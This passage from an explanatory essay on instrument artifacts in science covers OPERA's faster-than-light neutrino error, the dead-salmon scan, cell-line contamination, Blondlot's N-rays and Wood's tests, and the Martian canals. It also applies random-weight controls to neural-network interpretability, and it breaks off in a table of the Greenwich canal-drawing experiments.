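# Instrument artifacts mistaken for real phenomena, and real phenomena mistaken for artifacts

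## What an instrument artifact is and how a result is tested for one

An instrument artifact is a result that comes from the means of observation rather than from the thing under study. The source can be the instrument itself, the treatment of the specimen, the software that processes the data or the person who reads the output. Scientists learn to recognise the common artifacts of their own field, but unfamiliar ones can mislead them. They have announced discoveries that turned out to be artifacts, including N-rays (a supposed radiation), the canals of Mars and the mesosome (a supposed structure inside bacteria). They have also suspected real things of being artifacts, including the Golgi apparatus (a part of the cell), fast radio bursts (very brief flashes of radio waves from other galaxies) and quasicrystals (solids whose atoms are arranged in an order that never repeats).

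Data from an artificial setup are not necessarily an artifact. *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, by the philosopher Feest (2022), discusses a 1988 psychology experiment in which people rated cartoons while holding a pen between their teeth. The pen was meant to make them use their smiling muscles without knowing that the experiment was about smiling. They rated the cartoons slightly funnier than people who held the pen with their lips. Drawing a conclusion about smiling and amusement from these ratings requires assuming that the pen moves the right muscles, that the ratings track felt amusement, and that nothing else in the experiment raised the ratings. On Feest's account, researchers produce an artifact when they draw the conclusion and one of these assumptions is false.

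The philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen, of Washington University in St. Louis, define an artifact partly by a fault in the causal chain between object and data, and partly by what the researcher wants to learn. The university's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result* gives their example of kidney stones, which produce a sparkle in ultrasound images. An anatomist should ignore the sparkle because it isn't in the kidney, but a doctor looking for stones should pay attention to it.

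### Where errors enter

In *Experimental Artifacts and Scientific Realism*, Craver proposes sorting artifacts by the stage of an experiment at which they arise. A simple version has five stages: specimen, preparation, instrument, processing and observer.

The specimen may not be what its label says. Cancer researchers work on cell lines, populations of cells that go on dividing in the laboratory, and a vigorous line can take over a dish that held another. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* describes genetic tests on six widely used lines labelled as adenoid cystic carcinoma, a cancer that usually starts in the salivary glands, and none of the six was that cancer. Three were HeLa, a line that began with one woman's cervical cancer in 1951; one was human bladder cancer; and the other two came from a mouse and a rat. In *The ghosts of HeLa*, Horbach and Halffman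 (2017) counted 32,755 articles reporting research on misidentified cells. The mistake is still common enough to matter. *Cell line authentication* reports 216 misidentified lines among 4,138 in manuscripts that a journal considered over three years.

Preparing even a good specimen can add substances that appear in the measurement. An infrared spectrometer measures which wavelengths a substance absorbs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes how chemists could not always get an organic compound pure enough to measure alone, and sometimes had to mix it into an oil paste or dissolve it. The spectrum then also contained the lines of the oil or solvent, and a chemist who forgot this would attribute those lines to the compound.

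Other instrument artifacts have more mundane causes. OPERA, a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, timed the arrival of neutrinos from the CERN laboratory 730 km away. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass easily through rock. In September 2011 the OPERA team announced that the neutrinos appeared to travel 20 parts per million faster than light (CERN, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*). The detector's underground clock took its time from a GPS receiver on the surface, through 8.3 km of optical fibre. In a later, corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) explain that an optical cable had a bad connection at the clock. Less light got through, so the electronics took longer to register each pulse and the clock ran about 73 nanoseconds late, which made the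 neutrinos seem to arrive early.

A famous example of a processing artifact comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal correlated with the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that the software ran a separate statistical test on each small cube of the image, and nobody corrected for the number of tests. If a scan has 10,000 cubes and each test has a 5% chance of passing on noise alone, about 500 will pass even when there is no real signal.

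The observer can also introduce an artifact. Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024), in *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, had students watch a one-minute video of some 200 pigeons, pick a bird and count its pecks. Birds that the researchers picked at random averaged 1.3 pecks a minute. The students counted roughly 7 to 11, depending on whether they expected the birds to be full or hungry. Much of the excess came from their choice of bird. About a third of the randomly picked pigeons never pecked, compared with a tenth of those the students picked, because people asked to watch feeding look for a bird that is feeding.

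These errors differ in how much of the result remains true once they are corrected. Physics World's *Avoiding artefacts* defines an artefact as something the instrument shows "with no counterpart in reality". The salmon fits this definition, because no brain activity remains once the statistical mistake is removed. The neutrinos fit less well, because they did arrive and only their measured timing was wrong. When the OPERA team put the correct delay into the calculation, the same 15,223 events gave a sound measurement of the speed. An artifact in the wide sense therefore includes distortions of real things, so showing that a reading is distorted does not show that nothing is there.

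### Controls, blind tests, replication and independent methods

A control is a run in which the supposed cause is removed or altered to see whether the result still appears. The chemist's control is to measure the oil by itself, since any line that appears in both spectra may belong to the oil. Scanning the dead salmon was also a control, because its brain could not be thinking. A control can expose errors in any stage it shares with the real run, but not in other stages. The plain oil goes through the same spectrometer and calculations as the mixture, so it tests the preparation, instrument and processing together, but it cannot show that the sample bottle holds the wrong compound. Similarly, a comparison of treated and untreated cells may be flawless even though both dishes contain HeLa cells instead of the intended cells. Detecting that error requires a test of the specimen's identity,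 such as a genetic profile.

Physicists also test an instrument on something they know to be present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a new spectrometer should first reproduce the Balmer series, a well-established set of lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. If it misses those lines, its failure to detect something else is weak evidence that the thing is absent.

In a blind test, the observer does not know whether the supposed cause is present. This guards against bias at the observer stage, including in the many small decisions about what to count and when to stop. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment in which students ran ordinary rats through mazes. Students who believed their rats came from clever stock recorded better performances than those who believed the opposite. Holman and colleagues also matched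 blind studies in evolutionary biology with similar non-blind ones. The non-blind study had the larger effect in 53 of 83 pairs, and they estimated that effects were about 27% larger without blinding. The paired studies may have differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that blinding made the difference. The pigeon study also leaves the cause uncertain. The researchers assigned the "hungry" and "full" stories at random, but the assigned story made no clear difference to the peck counts. The counts were clearly related only to the expectations students stated afterward, so a busy pigeon may have produced the expectation rather than the reverse.

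Replicating a study is a good way to expose flukes, and replication by another laboratory with its own specimens and equipment can expose much more. Repeating a study with the same equipment does little to expose a constant fault. OPERA's original measurement used proton pulses 10.5 microseconds long, so nobody could tell which proton had led to which neutrino, and the researchers had to compare the shape of the pulse statistically with the spread of arrival times. In the autumn of 2011 CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long. Twenty neutrinos showed the same anomaly, and CERN said in an update that November that the test "confirms the accuracy of OPERA's timing measurement". The test ruled out a mistake in the statistical matching, but the arrival times still came from the clock with the bad cable.

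Two methods are independent when their possible errors have no common source, so that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, had its own timing system. It had detected only seven of the neutrinos, all consistent with the speed of light, but these were stronger evidence than OPERA's fifteen thousand, which all depended on the same timing system. The decisive evidence came from an unrelated source, the muons (heavier relatives of the electron) that cosmic rays produce. Some cross OPERA and then, 160 metres further on, a detector called LVD. Adam and colleagues report that the time difference between the two detectors jumped by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fibre. With the delay corrected, the neutrinos' lead over light shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds,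 well within the margin of error. The team's second paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), describes a new run in May 2012 with better timing, in which the lead was 0.6 nanoseconds, again compatible with zero.

Experiments can be only partly independent of each other. ICARUS and OPERA measured neutrinos from the same CERN beam, so if both had found them travelling faster than light, a fault at CERN could still have been the cause. Philosophers call a result robust when several independent methods produce it, but they disagree about how much robustness proves.

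### The likelihood ratio

All these checks bear on one quantity, the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the phenomenon is real) / P(result if it is not)

Suppose a detector gives a signal in 80 of 100 runs with a suspected source in place. To interpret that rate, we divide it by the false positive rate, which is how often the method gives a positive result when the phenomenon is absent. We measure the false positive rate with a control, here another 100 runs with the source removed. If the detector gives a signal in 5 of the control runs, the ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16. If it gives a signal in 80 of them, the ratio is 1, and the signal is not evidence of the source.

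Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds that the phenomenon is real gives the updated odds. If someone thought the phenomenon had a 10% chance of being real, their prior odds were 1 to 9, and a signal with a ratio of 16 raises them to 16 to 9, or 64%. A signal that is equally common in the control has a ratio of 1, so it is no evidence, however striking it looks, and even a thousand such signals would leave the odds at 1 to 9.

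Physicists distrusted OPERA's figure before anyone had found the bad cable because the prior odds were low. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987, though of much lower energy, had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. The bottom of the fraction is easy to underestimate because it has to cover every way the result could arise without the phenomenon, and a statistical test usually covers only chance. OPERA's fifteen thousand neutrinos made a chance fluctuation very unlikely but did not change the probability of a bad cable.

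### Accepting an artifact and dismissing a real phenomenon

A scientist can mistake an artifact for a real phenomenon, which statisticians call a false positive or type I error, or dismiss a real phenomenon as an artifact, which they call a false negative or type II error. For a given instrument and amount of data, guarding against one error makes the other more likely.

In the 1960s, particle physicists looked for new particles as bumps in a graph. By custom, they believed a bump that stood three standard deviations above the background (the standard deviation measures the usual size of random scatter). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the probability of such a bump arising by chance at any one place on a graph is 0.27%. Physicists were plotting so many graphs that chance bumps were bound to appear, so they raised the threshold to four standard deviations, which lowered the probability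 to 0.0064%. In a thousand places with no new particle, the old threshold lets through about 2.7 false bumps on average, and the new one about 0.06.

Now suppose a real particle should produce a bump 3.5 standard deviations high. Random scatter will shift the measured height up or down by about one standard deviation, so the particle passes the old threshold about 69% of the time and the new one only about 31%. The stricter rule removes nearly all the false discoveries, but also more than half of the true ones of this size. More data would make the real bump stand out further and reduce this trade-off, so physicists with a doubtful bump usually ask for more running time. When more data are impossible or too expensive to collect, someone has to decide whether a false discovery is worse than a missed one.

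A filter can also rule out a discovery before anyone analyzes the data. One experiment that might have found weak neutral currents, a way in which neutrinos interact with matter, originally recorded an event only when a high-energy muon came out. Neutral currents produce no such muon, so if the physicists had kept that design, they would have had no neutral-current events to analyze.

### Neural networks

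A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers, each of which combines numbers from earlier units according to weights set by training. The units' outputs for a particular input are the network's activations. There are too many to read directly, so researchers use interpretability tools to look for structure in them. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (a particular weighted combination of them). Whether a film review is favourable might be one. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers think carries out a particular computation. A tool that outputs features or circuits is an instrument in the sense used here, because its findings come from a chain of steps: someone chooses a network and some inputs, records activations, processes them (sometimes with a second network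 called a sparse autoencoder) and names the result. Any of these steps can produce a finding that is not part of the network's own computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with BERT, a language model, using random weights so that the network had learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple correlation analysis still found activation patterns that went with favourable or unfavourable reviews. The paper acknowledges that these correlations would probably vanish after a correction for the number of tests, but it also lists harder cases, where the effect is well above chance yet no larger than the same method finds in a random network. Anyone studying a trained network can easily run this control by giving the same architecture random weights and repeating the whole analysis.

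## N-rays and Robert Wood's tests in Blondlot's laboratory, 1903 to 1905

In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a well-known physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he soon named N-rays after the town. Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays less than eight years earlier and other radiations had followed, so another seemed plausible. Over the next year and a half physicists and doctors, nearly all of them French, reported more and more properties of N-rays, while many good experimenters elsewhere could not see them. The rays do not exist. Most of the evidence came from people watching very faint lights, which can seem to change because of how the eye works or what the observer expects.

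### From X-ray polarization to a new radiation

Light is polarized when it vibrates more in one direction across the beam than in the others. Nobody had managed to polarize X-rays, and Blondlot wondered whether they might already be polarized when they left the tube. *"N" Rays* (1905), the English edition of his papers, explains that each X-ray starts where a cathode ray (a stream of electrons) hits a target, and that the directions of the two rays define a plane, which might be the plane of polarization. To test this, he needed a detector with a direction of its own, so he used a tiny electric spark between two pointed wires, which he could turn, and judged its brightness by eye. When the spark lay parallel to the cathode rays, it looked dimmer if he blocked the X-rays with lead or glass. When he turned it upright, blocking them made no difference.

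Blondlot took this as proof of polarization. Quartz and sugar rotate the polarization of light, and they seemed to rotate that of his rays too. Mica altered it in a way that implied the rays were bending inside the crystal, so he tried a quartz prism. He put the spark to one side of the beam, and it brightened when he put the prism in. As far as anyone could tell, X-rays did not bend in a prism, so in March 1903 he concluded that he had been watching a different radiation, which came out of the tube along with the X-rays. Each step followed sensibly from the one before, but they all depended on how he judged the spark's brightness, so a mistake in that judgment would have affected every result.

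Blondlot then reported finding the rays in sunlight and in the light of an Auer burner (a gas lamp with a glowing mantle). To detect them, he could replace the spark with a small blue flame or a patch of calcium sulphide, which glows in the dark after exposure to light. The rays went through aluminium, wood and black paper, but a thin film of water stopped them. Pebbles left in the sun gave them out for days. Hardened steel also gave them out, including a knife more than twelve centuries old from a tomb in Lorraine. Holding a sun-exposed brick near the eyes made a clock face across a dim room easier to see.

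Measurements that did not depend on the eye detected no N-rays. Blondlot aimed the rays at a thermopile, which turns heat into an electric current. It responded to a candle 12 metres away, but not to N-rays. He also aimed them at a glowing platinum wire while measuring its electrical resistance, which would have revealed a warming of about a sixtieth of a degree. The wire seemed to brighten and dim as usual, but the meter did not move. Blondlot decided that N-rays brightened the wire without heating it, though the readings were at least as consistent with no change in the wire.

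In January 1904 Blondlot published wavelengths that he had measured by passing the rays through an aluminium prism and then through gratings of fine lines. They ran from about 8 to 18 nanometres, far shorter than visible light (green is about 530), although he had earlier expected them to be longer. He checked them with a second method, based on interference rings, and got 8.5 nanometres where the gratings had given 8.1, and 17 where they had given 17.6. The two methods were not fully independent, because both required him to find faint maxima by eye, and by the time he counted the rings he knew what the answer should be.

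### Who saw the rays and who did not

Other people's reports soon outnumbered Blondlot's. Augustin Charpentier, a physiologist at Nancy, reported that the human body gave out N-rays, most strongly near the nerve centres, and that the brain gave out more when it was active. The bibliography in Ramsey and Haseman's *An Investigation of N-Rays* (1904) lists seventeen notes that Charpentier published alone between December 1903 and July 1904. Hines (1996), in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, puts the number of confirming papers in the first year at 30 or more. The Spectator (1907) reported a total of 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906. Ramsey and Haseman, who worked in Indiana, remarked that until very recently every successful experimenter had been French. They knew of one English-speaking exception, F. E. Hackett, who published in Dublin.

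Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer, two of Germany's leading experts on radiation, could not reproduce the effects. Neither could John Butler Burke at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, who described his attempts in a letter to *Nature*, *The Blondlot n-Rays* (1904). In one test, Burke put a large phosphorescent screen in front of an Auer burner and covered half of it with lead, which should stop the rays, and half with thin aluminium, which should let them through. A sharp line should have divided a brighter half from a dimmer one, but the glow was uniform. The test was particularly good because the observer could compare the two halves directly, without having to remember how bright the screen had been a moment earlier.

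Burke still did not conclude that the rays were imaginary. He suggested that some people might be blind to them, and he thought there was little doubt that the effect was real, since Blondlot had measured a wavelength. He also assumed that someone else had moved the lead screens while Blondlot watched. Blondlot's published instructions for observers include no such precaution.

The idea that critics had insensitive eyes came from Blondlot himself. In November 1903 he wrote that some people saw the changes immediately, while others could hardly make them out without practice. This is reasonable up to a point, since people differ in how well they see in the dark. But in the same paper he recommended a 200-watt Nernst lamp (an early electric lamp with a ceramic filament), which he believed made the effects easily visible to anyone at the first trial. His later instructions were much more demanding,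 and he added that some people never succeed. He said the observer should not look straight at the screen or try to focus, and should remain "absolutely passive", rather as an impressionist painter looks at a landscape.

Blondlot's later claims made failure even harder to recognise. In February 1904 he announced a second variety, N1 rays, which dimmed a faint light instead of brightening it. He also reported that ordinary N-rays dimmed a screen for anyone who looked at it from a steep angle, and had no visible effect at some angle in between. He therefore thought it useless to demonstrate the rays to an audience. By then a screen that brightened, dimmed or stayed the same could be consistent with N-rays. If observers are considered competent only when they see the rays, failures to see them are not evidence against the rays. Sociologists of science call this circular reasoning the experimenters'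 regress.

### Lummer's explanation from vision in the dark

Lummer offered an explanation to the German Physical Society in November 1903, and *Nature* printed a translation as *M. Blondlot's n-Ray Experiments* (1904). The retina's light-sensitive cells are cones, which detect colour but need a fair amount of light, and rods, which work in much dimmer light but do not distinguish colours. The fovea, the small central spot people use to look straight at something, contains only cones. A very faint patch of light therefore looks brighter from the corner of the eye and can vanish when someone looks directly at it.

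In a typical N-ray experiment, an observer in a dark room views a small, dim patch. The eye drifts to wherever it gets the most light, so the rods help detect the patch. When someone puts a hand or a lead plate in the path of the rays, the observer wants to see the patch change and looks straight at it. Its image then falls on the fovea, the rods no longer contribute, and the patch looks dimmer and redder, with blurred edges. When the hand or plate is gone, the observer relaxes, the gaze drifts off and the brightness returns. These changes take a moment because the eye has to move and settle.

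Blondlot had reported these same details. A strip of paper grew darker and lost its sharp outline when he blocked the rays, a reflection turned reddish, and the changes took a noticeable time to appear. Lummer reproduced the effects in front of a large audience without any source of N-rays. He added that an observer who kept looking straight at the patch should see no change. Rubens told Lummer that he had looked at it this way and seen no brightening, even with a powerful Nernst lamp.

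Lummer acknowledged that night vision does not explain everything. It cannot explain why aluminium seemed to let the rays through and wet paper seemed to stop them, since the eye behaves the same in both cases. But observers who know which material is in the beam can see a difference because they look at the patch differently or expect a change. To test this, someone had to hide the choice of material from people who reported seeing the rays.

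### Wood's visit to Nancy

Robert W. Wood, an expert in optics at Johns Hopkins University, visited Blondlot's laboratory in Nancy in September 1904. According to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*, physicists who had failed to detect the rays met at that year's meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science and chose him to go. Hines instead says the journal *Nature* sent him. Wood spent about three hours in the laboratory. His letter, *The n-Rays* (1904), appeared in *Nature* on 29 September. It did not name Blondlot or Nancy, but as Hines remarks, everyone in the field knew whose laboratory it described.

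The first demonstration used a small spark behind ground glass. N-rays, focused by an aluminium lens, should have made it brighter, and a hand in the beam should have made it dimmer. Wood could see no change, which his hosts attributed to his eyes. He then asked them to watch the glass and tell him when he put his hand in the beam. They were never right. They called the glass alternately bright and dark while his hand was still, and when he moved it, the changes they reported were unrelated to its movements. Wood's eyesight could not explain this result, because the observers had said they could see the effect clearly.

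The experimenter next passed the rays through a slit about 3 mm wide and then through the aluminium prism, which was supposed to bend them and spread them into a spectrum. To find the bright places in the spectrum, he used a screw to move a thin line of phosphorescent paint across it, and he said that a movement of less than 0.1 mm changed the line's brightness. This surprised Wood, because a beam from a 3 mm slit, with no lens to refocus it, makes a strip roughly 3 mm wide for each wavelength. Neighbouring strips overlap, so details of a tenth of a millimetre should blur together. His hosts told him that such fine detail was one of the astonishing properties of the rays.

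Besides Wood's account, Blondlot's own paper of January 1904 supports the objection. He had used a slit 5 mm wide, placed 14 cm from the lamp filament, so the beam was spreading through about 2 degrees when it reached the prism. He nevertheless distinguished rays with refractive indices of 1.36 and 1.40. The refractive index measures how strongly a material bends a ray, and his prism would have sent these two in directions less than 1.5 degrees apart, so their beams would have overlapped at any distance.

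Wood removed the prism while the room was dark. He wrote that this "did not seem to interfere in any way with the location" of the bright and dim places. He then asked his hosts to use the phosphorescent line to determine whether he had placed the prism with its refracting edge to the right or the left. Neither the experimenter nor his assistant was right in any of three attempts, and they blamed fatigue.

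Three trials are not many, and someone who is only guessing will get all three wrong one time in eight. If the rays were real and the observer could tell left from right 95% of the time, three errors would happen about once in 8,000 attempts, so the result is about 1,000 times more likely if the observer was guessing. If fatigue had reduced the observer's accuracy to 60%, the result would be only about twice as likely under guessing. The excuse of fatigue therefore matters, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim, made during the same visit, that the observers could detect a shift of a tenth of a millimetre.

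The last tests used a large file made of hardened steel, which was supposed to emit N-rays and make luminous spots painted on a card more distinct when held near them. Wood held the file behind his back and moved his arm slightly towards the card and away from it, and his colleague described the same changes as before. The colleague also said that he could see the hands of a clock in the dim room only when he held the file near his eyes. Wood then held the file for him and secretly replaced it with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, but the colleague still reported seeing the hands.

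Blondlot had reported that wood gave out N-rays when compressed, but had listed it among the materials that do not store them. Charpentier had reported N-rays coming from the human body, so a defender might have argued that Wood's hand was the source. But that explanation would also have applied when his hand held the file, so the demonstration would no longer have been evidence that steel gives out N-rays.

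### The photographs

Photographs were Blondlot's best answer to the charge that the effect was in the eye. N-rays did not mark a photographic plate, so he photographed the spark instead. He exposed one half of a plate to the spark for five seconds while a lead screen kept the N-rays off the spark, then slid the plate along and exposed the other half for five seconds with the rays falling on the spark. He repeated this until each half had received the same total exposure, for instance ten exposures of each half over 100 seconds. He timed the exposures with a metronome and controlled the plate's movement with guides and stops. The half exposed with the rays came out darker on the negative. He reported that only one of about forty experiments failed.

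Wood watched someone make one of these photographs and found two faults. He estimated that the spark's brightness varied constantly by about 25%. The experimenter also moved the plate by hand, knowing which half was which, so he might unconsciously have held it a fraction of a second longer on one side. A quarter of a second too long on one half and a quarter of a second too short on the other would make the exposures differ by about 10%. Wood also doubted that a change too small for an average eye to notice would show up so distinctly in a photograph.

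Random flicker alone cannot explain the photographs, because it would have favoured each half about equally often, and nearly all of Blondlot's results favoured the N-ray half. Something must have caused that bias, and the hand timing was an obvious possible cause. The choice of spark may have contributed too. Blondlot adjusted the spark by trial and error, sometimes for a long time, until he judged it faint and regular enough to respond to N-rays. He attributed his one failure to a spark that had not been sensitive enough.

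Ramsey and Haseman came across another possible cause. They had hung a lead screen on cords to swing it in and out of the beam, and after weeks of failure they saw the spark dim when the screen went in and brighten when it came out. Then they changed the apparatus a little and the effect reversed. They noticed that the sound of the induction coil producing the spark was changing too, and that pressing on the table had the same effect. The weight of the swinging screen was tilting the table slightly and altering the coil's vibration. Blondlot's lead screen moved with his photographic plate, so a similar disturbance could have favoured one half without any bias in the timing.

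They also made photographs in which the side of a phosphorescent screen facing the lamp came out slightly denser than the shielded side. As a control, they blocked the supposed rays with a lead plate and let it get warm. The difference remained, and they attributed it to heat or to an uneven glow at the start. Although all their results were negative, they ended by saying they could not believe that men such as Blondlot and Becquerel would rush to publish without being certain.

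Wood proposed a blind test to settle the matter. Each of two screens would consist of two thin sheets of aluminium with paper between them and the edges sealed with wax. One would hold dry paper and the other wet paper, which should stop the rays. An assistant would choose a screen for each of a dozen or more photographs and record the choice, sometimes using the same screen two or three times running. The person exposing the plates would have no way of knowing which screen was in place. If the assistant chose at random, someone guessing would match twelve photographs to the right screens about once in 4,096 attempts. The test would also work with an unsteady spark, because an experimenter who couldn't tell the screens apart could not favour either one.

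Blondlot worked on the spark instead. A *Scientific American* report of October 1905, reproduced on The Mail Archive, describes new photographs he made with a telephone receiver in the spark's circuit, so that an assistant could listen for irregularities. The magazine accepted the photographs as proof of the rays. A steadier spark would address Wood's first objection, but the second remains as long as the person moving the plate knows which half should come out darker.

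### The prism in the pocket

The removed prism became the best-known part of the story, though Wood gave it only half a sentence in 1904. He did not say who was reading the positions, how many readings they took or how closely the readings agreed. Later accounts add details and are much more definite. MIT Libraries (2011) says Wood put the prism in his pocket. In a talk reposted as Esoteric Otherworlds' *n rays* (2013), which appears to be by the chemist Irving Langmuir, Wood asks for the measurements again with the prism in his pocket, and the results match the earlier ones perfectly.

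The fullest version goes back to William Seabrook's 1941 biography, *Doctor Wood*, and Tes' *Historic Blunders* retells it. After the first trick, Wood puts the prism back, but the assistant, now suspicious, thinks it is still missing and sees no rays. This would be a better experiment than any in the letter, because the observers would have seen a spectrum when they wrongly believed the prism was there and none when they wrongly believed it was missing. It is strange that Wood left this out in 1904, when he was trying to convince physicists and had room for less striking tests. Seabrook's account, published 37 years later, is weak evidence that it happened.

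In 1993 the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore raised broader doubts in *The Theatre of the Blind*. He asked why people who were so critical of Blondlot's reports readily trusted Wood's. There are grounds for the question, since Wood went, by his own account, "in a doubting frame of mind". AIP notes that Gerhard Dieke, his Royal Society biographer, called him a showman and a prankster. Wood also made his substitutions in secret and kept the score himself, and his letter includes no statement from anyone else present. He did not give the number of trials for the test with his hand.

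The case against N-rays is almost as strong without the prism story. The mistakes about the hand, the prism's orientation and the piece of wood are separate from it, and Wood described them more clearly. But Ashmore's doubts also apply to these three tests, since they too depend on Wood's word. Burke's evenly glowing screen, Lummer's demonstration, the thermopile that did not respond and the failures in Berlin and Indiana don't depend on Wood, but a believer could blame most of this evidence on poor apparatus or untrained eyes. Wood's tests were harder to dismiss because he used Blondlot's own equipment and observers, and having someone else repeat them was the best way to check his report.

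The *Revue Scientifique* published Wood's letter in French on 22 October 1904, and its editors suggested a test of their own. Blondlot would receive sealed boxes that looked alike, some containing hardened steel and others lead, and would say which ones gave out N-rays. He had already reported that the rays from steel went through 3 cm of oak, so a wooden box should not have blocked them. He declined in 1906, replying that the phenomena were too delicate for such a simple experiment, and that people should form their own opinion from their own experiments or from those of others they trusted.

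By then most scientists had given up on N-rays. The historian Mary Jo Nye, whom Hines quotes, found that the French Academy of Sciences received only one more account confirming the rays in the years after Wood's letter. Blondlot retired in 1909 but kept looking for them.

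## The canals of Mars and the limit of what a telescope can resolve

The canals of Mars, like N-rays, came from people judging things at the limit of their vision, though the canal observers were looking at a planet with real markings. In 1877 Giovanni Schiaparelli, director of the Brera Observatory in Milan, drew a set of fine dark lines across the bright areas of Mars. Over the next thirty years astronomers mapped hundreds more, and the American Percival Lowell argued that intelligent beings had made them. Spacecraft photographs later showed no such network. By then, tests on schoolboys in Greenwich had provided much of the good evidence for where the lines had come from.

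### From Schiaparelli's lines to Lowell's map

Schiaparelli called the lines *canali*, which can mean natural channels, and did not commit to any theory of what they were. English-language newspapers usually wrote "canals", which suggested engineering. *Mars in the Australian Press, 1875-1899* (2026) quotes an 1893 objection in the Melbourne newspaper *The Age* that nothing people normally call a canal would be visible on another planet.

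Nobody else saw the lines until the 1880s. According to *Mars Before the Space Age* (2008), a few other astronomers had seen them by 1892, but most could not see them and did not believe in them. Meanwhile, Schiaparelli had reported that some canals he had drawn as single lines now looked to him like two parallel ones, and on his map of 1888 almost all of them were double.

Lowell was a wealthy Bostonian who had very little experience observing planets. He received a book about Mars at Christmas 1893, and by the following June he was observing from his own site at Flagstaff, Arizona. Putnam and Sheehan (2021), in *A complicated relationship*, quote a talk he gave in May 1894, before his first night there, in which he said that the lines were probably the work of intelligent beings. His first logbook entries were less confident. On 19 June he wrote, "With the best will in the world, I can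 certainly see no canals." In August he suspected that there were many, but they were all too fleeting to draw. On 8 November he noted that he could see the web of lines around a dark spot called the Lake of the Sun "because I know it is there".

Lowell had his full theory by the end of July. He believed that Mars was drying out and that its inhabitants had built canals to carry water from the melting polar caps. He thought the canals themselves were too narrow to see and the visible lines were strips of vegetation along them. The map he published in 1895 has 184 named canals. He had seen most of them only in brief moments when the air steadied, but as Putnam and Sheehan point out, features glimpsed briefly look as definite on a map as any others.

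Edward Emerson Barnard, one of the best planetary observers of the time, was studying Mars in the same months with the 36-inch telescope at Lick Observatory. Around the Lake of the Sun he saw "a vast amount of detail", including some broad, irregular streaks where the maps had canals, but no straight narrow lines. Ten years later Lowell told Schiaparelli that there were two kinds of eye, a sensitive kind like Barnard's that was good for faint objects, and an acute kind that was necessary for seeing canals. Like Blondlot's claim that some people could not see N-rays, this distinction could excuse any failure to see the canals.

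### Detecting a mark and resolving it

Light spreads slightly when it passes through a telescope's opening, so the image of a point is a small blurred disc. If two points are too close together, their discs merge. The smallest angle at which an observer can separate them is roughly

θ = 1.22 λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, D is the diameter of the opening and θ is in radians. For green light, Schiaparelli's 8-inch telescope had a limit of about 0.7 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). When Mars is 16 arcseconds across, a fairly typical size for a good observing season, 0.7 arcseconds covers nearly 300 km at the centre of the disc. The 24-inch telescope that Lowell installed in 1896 had a limit of 0.23 arcseconds, or just under 100 km. Moving air usually blurs the image more than this, so observers wait for the rare moments when it is still.

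A dark line can be visible even if it is much narrower than the resolution limit, because it dims a whole strip of the image. This is why people can see a distant telegraph wire against the sky, but not a dot of the same width. Lowell estimated that one well-known canal, the Phison, consisted of two lines, each perhaps 20 miles (32 km) wide. That is about a third of his telescope's limit, but a line that narrow could still have been visible.

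If several dots lie in a row, closer together than the telescope's resolution limit, their blurred discs merge into a streak that the observer cannot tell from a real line. The eye has a similar limit, and it can also join marks that are slightly too faint or too close together to see properly.

### The Greenwich experiments

E. Walter Maunder, who photographed and measured sunspots at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, suggested in 1894 that the canals were a blend of details too small to see separately. Two rival explanations also treated the lines as unreal. N. E. Green thought they were the edges of areas that differed slightly in shade, and B. W. Lane's experiments suggested that the outlines of the large dark areas were enough to make people imagine lines between them. *Experiments as to the Actuality of the “Canals” observed on Mars* (Evans and Maunder, 1903) describes thirteen tests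 of these ideas.

Evans and Maunder's observers were boys from the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich, mostly aged twelve to fourteen, who had never seen Mars through a telescope and knew nothing of the dispute. Usually about twenty took part in a test. They sat 15 to 62 feet from a disc, 3 to 6 inches wide, that showed the main dark areas of Mars, and copied it. Evans and Maunder told them to draw everything they could see and were sure of, gave no hint that there might be lines or dots, and watched to make sure nobody copied a neighbour.

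In the first experiment, the disc had six black dots but no lines. Five of the six boys sitting about 35 feet away joined some of the dots with fine straight lines, which matched canals on maps of Mars. The fourteen boys in the other rows, some nearer and some farther away, drew no lines. In experiment 7, the disc showed the outlines of the dark areas but no small markings, and none of the nineteen boys drew a canal. This counted against Lane's explanation, although Evans and Maunder acknowledged that boys with more practice might have seen lines on this disc too.

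Experiments 8 to 11 all used one drawing. It was based on one of Schiaparelli's, but in place of his canals it had small irregular marks scattered at random and a few winding ones like rivers. The results depended strongly on distance:

| Distance in feet | Boys | Canals drawn | Canals per boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 17 | 8 | 26 | 3.25 |
| 19 | 5 | 16 | 3.20 |
| about 23 | 9 | 36 | 4.00 |
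| about 25 | 3 | 15 | 5.00 |
| about 28 | 8 | 21 | 2.63 |
| about 33 | 9 | 15 | 1.67 |
| about 37 | 11 | 14 | 1.27 |

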